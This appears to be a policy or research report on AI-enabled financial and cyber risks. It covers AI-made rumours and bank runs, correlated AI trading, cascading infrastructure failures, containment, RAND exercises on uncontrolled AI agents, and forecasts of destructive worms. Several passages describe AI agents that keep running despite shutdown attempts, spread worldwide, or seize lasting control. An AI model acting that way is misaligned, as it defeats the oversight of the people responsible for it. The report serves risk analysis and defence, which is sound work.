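AI has since made this kind of hoax easier. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) recalls that in May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media and briefly lowered Dow futures. Officials quickly denied the explosion and prices recovered, so like the earlier hoax, it caused no lasting fall.

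### Why a rumour can break a sound bank

Depositors are harder to calm than share traders. Traders who know that a rumour about a company is false can profit by buying its shares cheaply, which pushes the price back up. But depositors may be wise to withdraw their money even when they know that a rumour about their bank is false, because the bank could fail if enough other people withdraw theirs.

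In a 1983 model, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed why banks are vulnerable to runs. A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but lends most of their money for long periods, which works as long as few of them withdraw at once.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out the other $8,000. The loans will bring in $9,600 after a year, but only $4,800 if the bank has to sell them today. Each depositor can take $100 now or wait a year for an equal share of whatever is left.

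| People who withdraw today | What each of them gets | What each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 | $120 |
| 36 | $100 | $100 |
| 50 | $100 | $72 |
| 68 | $100 | Nothing |
| 100 | $100 for the first 68, nothing for the rest | Nobody waits |

If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw, everyone else does better by waiting. If more than 36 withdraw, waiting pays less than withdrawing, so everyone should rush to withdraw. Either outcome can happen simply because people expect it, and the bank's loans are equally good in both cases.

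A rumour can therefore cause a run by convincing people that enough others will withdraw, even if they don't believe the bank is in trouble. Deposit insurance works because if the government guarantees everyone's $100, nobody loses by waiting, whatever the others do.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and had assets of about $209 billion. In early March 2023 it sold bonds at a loss and announced that it needed to raise capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress, and talk of a run spread on social media.

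On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. That was about 25 times the daily rate at Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, where depositors withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days in 2008.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, described the day in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025). That morning SVB had pledged only a little over $5 billion in collateral for emergency loans, against more than $150 billion of uninsured deposits. Around midday it asked to borrow against that collateral, and the Federal Reserve agreed, but the money was gone within hours. Staff then worked through the night to pledge more, according to Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023).

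Mortgage Professional America's *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure* reports that SVB's managers expected to lose over $100 billion more in deposits on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day. Two days later the government guaranteed all of its deposits, and the Federal Reserve opened a new emergency lending programme for other banks.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank is good evidence of how fast a bank run can now be, but much weaker evidence of what a false rumour could do, because the bank's losses on its bonds were real. Its customers were also unusual, as many were companies with deposits far above the insurance limit, then $250,000, and they often had the same investors and heard the same advice.

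### Would people run from an AI-made rumour?

The most quoted evidence is a British study from February 2025 by the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They asked 500 people about false, AI-made stories about a bank. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6 percent said they would be extremely likely to move their money after seeing such a story, and 27.2 percent somewhat likely. The two companies also projected that £10 spent on online adverts could shift up to £1 million of deposits.

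The projection is hard to believe. It assumes that 1,000 adverts would make at least 405 people move their money, but people usually click on fewer than one online advert in a hundred, and moving savings takes more effort than clicking. If one person in a thousand responded, the £1 million would fall to about £2,500. The poll is more useful, although it records what people say they would do. Most of them probably had less in the bank than the £85,000 that British deposit insurance then covered, which suggests that many depositors either don't know about the insurance or don't rely on it.

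The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classed the threat as a hazard rather than an incident because no AI-driven bank run had yet occurred.

Other researchers have replaced the depositors with language models. *Bank Run, Interrupted* gives simulated customers different characteristics, such as age and income, shows them a viral panic post and tests which messages from the bank might calm them. It compares their answers with those of real people before using the simulated answers to model how withdrawals spread. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), simulated depositors see their neighbours' posts and the latest withdrawal rates, then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the bank runs out of cash, it has to sell assets. Each new round starts with the depositors' latest posts.

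Simulating bank runs with language models is a low-cost way to compare a bank's possible responses, which would be unethical to test by starting a real panic. But these simulations can't show how often a real rumour would cause a run, because the models have learned how bank runs are usually described and, unlike real depositors, have no savings at risk.

### What Danielsson and Uthemann expect of AI

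The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that AI worsens existing weaknesses in the financial system rather than posing a fundamentally new threat to its stability. It worsens, above all, heavy borrowing, the rush for cash in a crisis and the difficulty of knowing what other firms hold.

One risk is that criminals, terrorists or hostile states could use AI to manipulate markets or to look for where an attack on the financial system would do the most harm.

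Firms may also rely on AI most when it is least reliable, which Danielsson and Uthemann call "wrong-way risk". Crises are rare and differ from one another, so a model has few examples to learn from.

Their other two concerns are speed and synchronisation, meaning that similar models act alike. Suppose 100 firms each have a 5 percent chance of selling in response to a certain false signal. If they decide independently, the chance that 20 or more sell together is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 sell. On average five firms sell in either case, but only the shared model can easily produce a crash. A shared model also makes an attack easier, because the attacker has to fool only one model.

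In August 2007 several hedge funds lost heavily within days, apparently because one of them sold a large holding and the others' computer models had chosen much the same shares. The claim that today's AI models could also trade in step rests mostly on argument, with some support from simulations. *TwinMarket* (2025), for example, feeds fabricated bad news to a simulated market of AI investors to study how panic spreads among them. Such simulations are a fair test of a market in which language models trade, though language models are a poor stand-in for human investors.

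The current risk of a panic among AI models depends on how much those models decide. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, says that in many areas of finance people still make the decisions with AI's help, though firms are moving towards letting AI act under supervision. In high-speed share trading, automated systems have long acted with even less human involvement. A panic among AI models is therefore most plausible in markets for shares, futures and currencies, and less plausible in lending or corporate banking.

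Speed could also change the bank-run model. If companies let AI agents manage their cash, an agent may conclude within seconds that other agents are about to withdraw. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. AI could also make a run less likely, since an agent that can quickly check a bank's accounts may ignore a rumour that would have frightened a person. But in the model, an agent that knows the bank is sound may still withdraw if it expects others to.

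### Extortion, short selling and rumour together

The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, argues that AI agents could combine several of these methods. It asks readers to imagine ransomware hitting regional banks while someone sells their shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. AI-made rumours would add to the panic. The evidence for the parts varies a lot:

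- **Extortion** is well documented, for example in the 2023 attack on ICBC's brokerage.
- **Short selling by extortionists** has been offered but not proved. In April 2021 DarkSide, the group that attacked Colonial Pipeline a few weeks later, offered to warn traders before it named listed companies as victims. Nobody has shown that a trader accepted.
- **AI-made rumours that start a run** have been the subject of polls and simulations only.
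- **Agents that run the whole scheme** are an argument. No agent is known to have traded on a panic it caused.

The article also describes an attack in March 2025 in which someone allegedly fed misleading data to trading models at several Western institutions. It cites no source and says the details are confidential, so the claim is weak evidence.

The plan also has practical problems. If ransomware knocks a bank offline, the bank may be unable to pay anyone, so a run on it would have to wait until its systems came back, although customers of similar banks could start withdrawing at once. Large bets against a company shortly before an attack leave records with brokers. In 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay out if the club's shares fell, and those purchases helped the police find him.

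Like theft, the scheme makes money only while someone controls it. If the operator lost control, the agents might keep spreading rumours without anyone trading on them. That risk would make the scheme less attractive to criminals, but the rumours would still harm the bank.

### Which defences act fast enough

| Defence | How soon it acts | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trading halt | Seconds | Stopped the fall in futures in 2010 |
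| Public denial | Minutes | Reversed the effect of the false tweet in 2013 |
| Cancelled trades | Hours | Undid the most extreme trades of 2010, but few of Knight's |
| Deposit insurance | Already in place | Protected SVB's small depositors, but most of its deposits were above the limit |
| Emergency lending | Hours to a day | Came too late for SVB |
| Guarantee of all deposits | Three days after the SVB run | Helped to contain runs on other banks |

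Trading halts are the only defence that can keep up with trading programs, because they don't depend on a human decision. A halt gives people time to check a false report, though it can't correct one. After 2010, US regulators extended halts to individual shares and revised those for the whole market. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, said the new measures had limited the effects of Knight's error (CMS's *SEC* (2012) reprints her statement). A fall of 1 percent, as in 2013, is too small to trigger a market-wide halt.

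Cancelling trades is slower and deliberately limited. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* describes rules from 2012 that let exchanges cancel trades in a share priced above $50 only if they were at least 3 percent beyond the price that triggered a halt. For the cheapest shares, the threshold was 10 percent. If exchanges cancelled every trade that somebody regretted, few people would dare to buy during a panic, when the market most needs buyers.

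Bank withdrawals have no comparable automatic halt. Deposit insurance is the best protection because it works before a rumour starts, but it protects households much better than companies with large balances. If most of a bank's customers are insured and know it, the bank could probably survive a rumour that would empty one like SVB.

For everyone else, the defence is emergency lending, and how fast it arrives depends mainly on preparation. Silicon Valley Bank received a loan within hours against collateral it had already pledged, but ran out of time to pledge the rest. More collateral might only have delayed its failure, since its losses were real. But a sound bank facing a false rumour has good assets and too little cash, so a large enough loan on the same day could save it.

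## How damage passes between sectors and how it is contained

Most essential services depend on others, so an attack on one can stop several. For example, a same-day loan can save a sound bank from a run started by a rumour, but only if the bank has electricity and a working connection to the central bank.

The number of machines an attacker hits is a poor guide to the damage. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed more than twelve times as many computers as NotPetya infected, yet published estimates of its cost are well below NotPetya's $10 billion. Much of NotPetya's cost also fell on companies it never infected. Halstead and Righetti rely on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which looked at eight companies outside Ukraine that the worm hit directly. Those eight lost $1.8 billion, while companies further down their supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The $7.3 billion probably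 overstates the harm to society, since rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales.

### A model of linked failures

Welburn and Strong (2022), in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, distinguish failures that cascade from one organisation to the next from failures that share a cause, such as a flaw in common software. The usual way to estimate a cascade is the inoperability input–output model, which Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted from an older model of what industries buy from one another:

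q = Aq + c

Here q lists each sector's inoperability, the share of its planned output that it fails to deliver. Each entry in the matrix A gives the share of one sector's loss that passes to another. We use c for the loss the attack causes directly. *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, by Barker and Santos, defines c as a fall in demand, but the arithmetic is the same. The solution is q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix.

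Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack directly removes 30 percent of a region's power. Every 10 percent of power lost stops 6 percent of payments, and every 10 percent of payments lost removes another 1 percent of power, for example because power stations cannot pay for fuel.

- Power: q₁ = 0.1q₂ + 0.30
- Payments: q₂ = 0.6q₁

Substituting the second line into the first gives q₁ = 0.30/0.94, or about 32 percent. The payment system loses about 19 percent of its output (q₂), even though the attackers never touched it. The loss that comes back to power from payments adds only two percentage points, but it grows quickly when both links are strong. If the two links were 0.9 and 0.6, power would lose 65 percent and payments 59 percent.

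A version with time in it shows why the length of an outage matters so much:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

K contains a recovery rate for each sector. Suppose the same attack cuts power by 30 percent on the first day and does nothing further, and both sectors recover at the same rate.

| Recovery rate per day | Power lost in total | Payments lost in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 days' output | 0.38 days' output |
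| 0.1 | 3.2 days' output | 1.9 days' output |

The attack is the same in both rows, but recovery takes five times as long in one, so the loss is five times as large. Analysts convert these losses to money by multiplying each sector's loss by the value of its daily output and adding the results.

### What the model leaves out

Barker and Santos point out that this equation cannot represent reserves, which delay a loss instead of speeding up the recovery. They extend it to cover cases such as a refinery that stops producing but keeps delivering until its tanks are empty. Backup generators similarly delay losses from a power cut. If banks' generators cut the payments link from 0.6 to 0.1, payments would lose only 3 percent in the example until the fuel ran out. Barker and Santos also cite researchers who warn that companies have reduced such reserves by having supplies arrive just when they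 need them.

The basic model also leaves out substitution, such as customers paying in cash or buying from another firm. It assumes that twice the power loss does twice the harm, although a hospital may manage for a day on its generator and then have to move its patients. Leaving out reserves and substitution makes the estimates too high, while leaving out such thresholds can make them too low.

The data on links between sectors are another weakness, because they come mainly from statistics on what industries buy from one another. A bank cannot work without electricity and telephone lines, but it spends little on them compared with salaries.

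This may explain a surprising result in Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, which applies the model to six cyberattacks and failures in the United States. It puts the cost of an attack that cripples the main internet providers, with recovery taking about a week, at only $1.5 billion, or roughly 0.4 percent of what the country produces in a week. That seems far too low.

The largest loss in Eling's article is $62.1 billion, or 0.3 percent of US GDP, from an attack on hospitals whose damage takes two to three weeks to repair. Under more favourable assumptions about disruption and recovery, the same attack costs $6.2 billion. A coordinated attack on energy, manufacturing, finance and other sectors costs between $24.2 billion and $47.1 billion, less than the upper figure for hospitals alone. The assumptions evidently matter more than the number of sectors. An earlier version,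 *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Eling, Elvedi and Falco, 2023), gave a maximum of $35 billion.

### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

In October 2023, Lloyd's published a scenario, developed with Cambridge, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. North America loses $1.13 trillion of this, about 18 times Eling's largest figure for the United States.

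The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by their probability. Lloyd's estimates that the mildest would cost $2.2 trillion and has a 3.32 percent chance of happening within five years. The worst would cost $16 trillion and has a 0.12 percent chance, and the version in between has a 0.50 percent chance. The chance of any of the three happening is about 4 percent, and multiplying this by $3.5 trillion gives the $140 billion that Lloyd's calls the expected loss.

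The world produces goods and services worth $3.5 trillion in about 12 days. A payments outage of a few days could not directly cost that much, so most of the loss must come from lasting damage to the economy in the following years. The estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about those years. Like the "Business Blackout" scenario, it also assumes the attack succeeds. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's itself says such attacks "have never been seen".

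### What past cyber catastrophes have cost

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance and economic security, thinks scenarios like this one extrapolate too far from too little data. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published loss estimates for 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together the events cost about $356 billion, a tenth of the loss in the Lloyd's scenario and only slightly more than natural disasters cost in 2024. No event since 2009 has cost as much as the average of $14.8 billion.

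Johansmeyer argues that the economic effects of cyberattacks are "largely a function of time", and that victims can usually reverse the damage. Johansmeyer notes that Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of places to repair, and that crews sometimes had to clear debris to reach them. Software is easier to restore, but the argument does not hold for a destroyed generator or for records that have no clean copy.

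Johansmeyer admits that the data are poor. Many estimates come from popular articles that give no method, and in several cases he had to choose between widely different figures. Halstead and Righetti note that speakers and sources at one congressional hearing in 2003 put the cost of the SoBig worm at between $500 million and $30 billion. Johansmeyer uses $37 billion for SoBig, or $73 billion in 2025 dollars.

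The early figures are probably too high. If so, cyber catastrophes have cost even less than he thinks, which supports his main conclusion. But it would also weaken his claim that losses have fallen steeply since 2007. SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004) together account for 41 percent of the total, and without those uncertain estimates the fall would be much smaller.

The main reply to Johansmeyer is that few recorded attacks were meant to do as much damage as possible. WannaCry had a kill switch, NotPetya was aimed at one country, and the most capable attackers have mostly held back. Another Johansmeyer article, *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, puts total losses from cyber catastrophes caused by states at $40 billion over 26 years. Sulmeyer (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has done the most to keep cyber operations from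 having broad, lasting effects, and that AI agents will relieve that shortage.

This reply is persuasive for peacetime but less so for Ukraine, where Russia did far more damage with missiles than with software even in wartime. The record is therefore good evidence that very costly attacks are hard to carry out with human labour. It cannot set an upper limit on their cost, because two events make up so much of the total that one more large event could change that total substantially.

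### Containment, from minutes to years

If the damage from an attack depends mostly on how long services stay down, containing the attack and recovering quickly matter as much as keeping attackers out. The timings below are rough.

| Step | When it takes effect | What it does | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating networks | Minutes to hours | Stops the spread | Nobody knows which systems are infected |
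| Cutting off servers and computing | Hours to days | Stops agents that use hosted models or rented machines | Hijacked machines have many different owners |
| Working by hand | Hours | Keeps a reduced service going | Too few trained staff |
| Restoring from offline copies | Days to months | Brings back normal service | Damaged copies, or agents still in the network |
| Replacing equipment | Weeks to years | Repairs physical damage | Long waits for large items such as transformers |

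Isolation becomes more urgent the faster an attack spreads. If a worm doubles every 10 minutes, waiting an hour multiplies the infections by 64. An hour's delay adds only 2 percent at the University of Toronto worm's rate of one doubling in about 30 hours. People have time to decide how to isolate a slow swarm of agents, but a fast worm requires automatic disconnection, much as a market crash requires automatic trading halts.

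Isolation also causes harm. When Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline, partly as a precaution, drivers ran out of fuel just as they would have if the attackers had reached the controls. An operator loses less if it can disconnect only part of its network instead of all of it.

Cutting off agents' access to computing power works best when they use a hosted model and the host has noticed them. If the agents run on hijacked machines, defenders can take down the servers that coordinate the attack, but copies that make their own decisions may continue without those servers.

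Working manually gives organisations time to make repairs, but often not enough. Few organisations in the SANS survey could fully sustain manual work for more than two days, while repairs can take months. Repairs took that long at Ukraine's power distributors after the 2015 attack, but the distributors could keep operating by hand in the meantime, unlike a laboratory or a payment system.

Restoring systems from backups requires at least one backup the attack could not reach, and Maersk had one partly by luck. Agents that survive elsewhere can break back into restored systems, so when several organisations share a network, the first to recover may need to stay disconnected until the others have recovered too.

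Few cyberattacks have forced victims to replace equipment on a large scale. If one did, the length of the outage would depend mainly on the wait for parts, and utilities that had lost the same kind of transformer would compete for the same few spares.

### What officials did in RAND's exercises

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, ran four two-hour exercises to test how US officials might respond to an attack by AI agents that nobody controls. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

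In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories.

The participants favored one of two responses, which would be hard to combine, depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed an AI agent acting alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

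Neither response would work well against an attack that a state launched and then lost control of. Retaliation would not stop the agents, and the state that built them might have the information defenders needed most.

Participants thought some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating possibly compromised data centres. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, which ones the government could shut down, or what harm a shutdown would do. In all four exercises they wanted to disconnect selected systems rather than everything at once. Smith and colleagues report that participants thought the government currently had little ability to do this, because private companies own and operate the systems and many robots come from abroad.

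Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because attackers might disable a switch that relied on software. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. The options for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. These weapons could destroy equipment that the attack had left intact, turning an outage of days into one of months.

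These exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would lack than of what an attack could do. Of the 50 participants in RAND's exercise, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. RAND chose a scenario in which the agents had already spread across the world. But the participants had trouble deciding what to unplug, and officials would face the same problem in a much smaller attack by less capable agents if it crossed several sectors.

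### Who could coordinate the response?

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a 2026 analysis by Andrew Faulhaber, finds a similar gap in how the government is organised. CISA is the national coordinator in a major cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other parts of the government. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which is meant to bring the agencies together, is an informal forum. Private companies own most critical infrastructure and do not have to cooperate unless certain regulations, contracts or emergency powers require it.

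Faulhaber recommends giving the lead agency more authority and setting up a physical operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and local governments would work side by side. They would meet in person because an attack across several sectors would probably disrupt digital communications. Participants in one of RAND's exercises raised the same problem and wanted a separate, trusted way to communicate.

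An operations centre would help only if it were ready before the attack, because officials could not assemble one in the hours when isolation does the most good. It would also not settle who can order a private company to shut down or who pays. A pipeline company that shuts down on official advice loses money and may face lawsuits, so it will want to know both beforehand. Faulhaber's other proposals, including joint exercises and free sharing of threat information, would build trust between companies and the government but would not answer these questions.

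Damage is most serious when several sectors fail together, because each sector's recovery plan tends to assume that the others still work. A hospital's generator needs fuel deliveries, and the fuel supplier needs electricity for its pumps and a way to take payment. Power crews need telephones to coordinate repairs, but telephone masts need power once their batteries run down.

When analysts give each sector a fixed recovery rate, the input–output model does not account for the rates falling together in a joint failure. If a shortage of power, fuel and communications cut both recovery rates in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.1, the total loss would be five times as large, even without any further attack.

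Some of these circular dependencies are easy to break in advance, for instance by storing more fuel at hospitals or giving repair crews radios that do not depend on the telephone network. Others require someone to decide who gets scarce power and fuel first. CISA could recommend priorities, but under the arrangements Faulhaber describes, it has no clear authority to make other agencies follow them.

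## How likely analysts think such attacks are

How much a government or utility should spend on spare fuel, radios and shutdown plans depends partly on how likely it is to need them. Published forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks range from near certainty to a few hundredths of a percent a year, in large part because they cover different events.

### Five events that people confuse

| Event | What would count |
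|---|---|
| More AI-assisted crime | Criminals use AI to break into more systems, faster |
| A $10 billion worm | One worm does as much damage as NotPetya |
| A $100 billion attack on infrastructure | For example, about 100 million Americans lose power for a week |
| A swarm nobody can stop | AI agents keep running although their operator, the model's maker and the authorities all try to shut them down |
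| An AI takeover | AI systems gain lasting control over governments or armed forces |

AI-assisted crime already happens, while an AI takeover has no precedent, so a forecaster can be confident about AI-assisted crime and doubtful about a takeover. The events can also happen independently. A worm with fixed code could do $10 billion of damage without any swarm, and a swarm on hijacked television boxes could be impossible to remove but do little harm.

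In February 2026 Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what the first major AI-enabled attack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", though he did not know whether it would take one year or five. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy". Both could be right, since Hayden was forecasting the size of the attack and Easterly the method.

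Forecasts also differ in what they assume. Amodei's botnet warning was about what a swarm might be able to do and left open whether anyone would launch one. Other forecasts apply only if something else happens first, such as the release of a dangerous model without safeguards. Quoting them without that condition makes them sound much more pessimistic than they are.

### Building an estimate from its parts

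Halstead and Righetti published the most transparent estimate, which covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They sort attackers into five classes. For each class, they estimate the probability that its members could build such a worm within a year and the probability that at least one of them would be willing to release it. The table shows their median estimates, assuming AI improves no further, and rough numbers of attackers from their survey.

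| Attacker | How many | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 1 million | About 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
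| State such as the US, China or Russia | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The last column is the product of the three before it. To combine the classes, the model works out the chance that none of them attacks and subtracts it from 1:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

With these figures, P is about 4.2 percent a year. Halstead and Righetti's range for the damage is $10 billion to about $150 billion, with a midpoint of about $39 billion on a logarithmic scale. The expected damage is therefore about $1.6 billion a year. The historical rate is similar to P, at about 6 percent a year, based on one worm of NotPetya's size in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025.

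Nearly all of this risk comes from states, because the strongest ones can build a destructive worm, though they rarely want to. A million hobbyists almost certainly include someone who would release such a worm, but they can't build one. AI is dangerous in this model mainly because it could let people who already want to release a worm build one.

The more potential attackers there are, the more likely it is that at least one would be willing to release such a worm. If only one professional hacker in 5,000 would do so, the chance that at least one of 10,000 would is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent.

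If AI enabled a quarter of professional hackers to write elite exploits and nothing else changed, the chance of an attack from this class would rise from 0.007 to 1.7 percent, and the total would rise from 4.2 to 5.8 percent. The increase is small because these hackers would still have only an 8 percent chance of building the rest of the worm. If AI raised that to 50 percent as well, the total would be about 14 percent. A test of whether a model can write exploits therefore misses the risk added by its help with the rest of the worm.

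The model may also understate the risk because it gives everyone in a class the same ability. It treats "a quarter of hackers" as a 25 percent chance that all of them can write the exploit. In reality, ability varies within a class, and one person who is both able and willing would be enough. If 2 percent of professional hackers could build the whole worm (a quarter times 8 percent) and one in 5,000 were willing, the chance of there being at least one such person is about 4 percent among 10,000 hackers and 33 percent among 100,000. Both headcounts are within the survey's range. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

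### What GovAI's survey found

Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey other people. In July and August 2025, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments, answered. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters answered again but only 4 experts did.

Respondents considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI stops improving. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume the model is open-weight and has no safeguards.

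The first wave included questions about how likely a data-damaging worm was to cost the economy $10 billion or more in 2026, and how much damage all such worms would do that year.

| Median answer | Baseline | If AI enables elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion worm, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| $10 billion worm, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage in the year, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
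| Expected damage in the year, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The probability roughly triples in both groups, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that expected damage rises two- to fivefold. They think the baseline damage figures are implausible, because those figures are about ten times what one would expect from past worms. Very unlikely outcomes account for much of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total. The relative increases are therefore more useful than the dollar amounts.

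The respondents disagreed most about whether hackers would be willing to attack. Halstead and Righetti give a 4 percent chance that any team of ten experienced hackers would release a data-damaging worm. The median expert gave 60 percent and the median superforecaster 90 percent. Halstead and Righetti base their figure on the behaviour of criminal groups, none of which is known to have released a worm meant to do broad damage, even when worms were easier to build. Even Russia, which rarely prosecutes its hackers, arrested members of the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack after the attack caused a diplomatic incident. The argument is good for criminals but weaker for terrorist groups, which the estimate also covers and which have less to lose, though none has launched a major worm.

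Small differences in wording and method also produced large differences in the results. Putting the second wave's median answers through the formula above gives about a 38 percent chance of an attack in a year for the experts and 26 percent for the superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters in the first wave, who were asked nearly the same question directly, said 12 and 5 percent. Part of the gap arises because different experts answered, some worms would cost less than $10 billion, and multiplying medians is only approximate.

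The survey has other limits. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. The experts could not discuss their answers with one another, and because there were only four, one changed answer can shift the median a long way. Nobody can check the accuracy of a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs.

The median expert expected AI to reach the critical capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029 (a later chapter of the study gives 2032 and 2030). Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts, which predate Claude Mythos, "now appear conservative". The two don't think AI has reached that level, because nobody has released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they cannot rule out that an open-weight version would reach it.

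Mythos produced an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that gives the attacker full control and needs no action from the user. This was close to an elite exploit, but FreeBSD runs on too few machines for the attack to qualify. Specialists were involved, as with the WeChat worm, so the case doesn't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do.

Respondents also thought the risk would be lower if developers kept such a model behind safeguards or gave defenders unrestricted access four months before everyone else. Several doubted four months would be enough.

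### What officials and insurers expect

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*). The agency thinks China is likely to be the best equipped to carry them out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's forecast about AI-powered malware, which uses the phrase "highly likely". This means roughly 80 to 90 percent on the scale British intelligence analysts use. The headline of *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) uses only "likely", which means 55 to 75 percent on the same scale. Such terms aren't standard everywhere. Halstead and Righetti use "highly unlikely" for 2 to 5 percent, while British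 analysts use it for 10 to 20 percent.

The British forecast is about an attack, whether or not it causes an outage. Switzerland has already confirmed that attackers using AI agents breached two infrastructure operators, without major outages. A similar breach in Britain could make the forecast come true, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how likely a $100 billion disaster is.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, most attackers will still want money or secrets, and few will want an attack they cannot control. Loss of control would then more likely be accidental than deliberate. Most people Axios interviewed in February similarly thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

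Officials are less sure about timing. In June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance wrote that the timeline for AI's effect on cyber operations "is not years, it is months". In November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. More recently, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that continuing progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

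Insurers often express a risk as a return period, the average time between events. Lloyd's gave its scenario of a $3.5 trillion attack on payments a chance of about 4 percent in five years, or once in 125 years. The worst version, with a 0.12 percent chance in five years, would happen about once in 4,000 years. But these return periods hold only if the yearly risk stays the same, and AI may be changing it. If the risk began at 0.8 percent a year and doubled annually, the chance of an attack within five years would be about 23 percent instead of 4 percent.

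War could also raise the risk quickly. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasting platforms that put the yearly chance of war between the most capable cyber powers at 0.4 to 4 percent. They assume a 20 to 50 percent chance that such a war would lead one of these states to release a destructive worm. The combined chance is 0.1 to 2 percent a year, or up to two-thirds of the 3 percent chance they give that one of these states would be willing to release one.

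### Bridgewater's one in three

The most striking number of late 2026 comes from an investor. Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, write that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates manages its money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. They give several reasons:

- Attackers have used about twice as many unpatched, previously unknown flaws since the first open-weight models with strong hacking skills appeared.
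- The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days.
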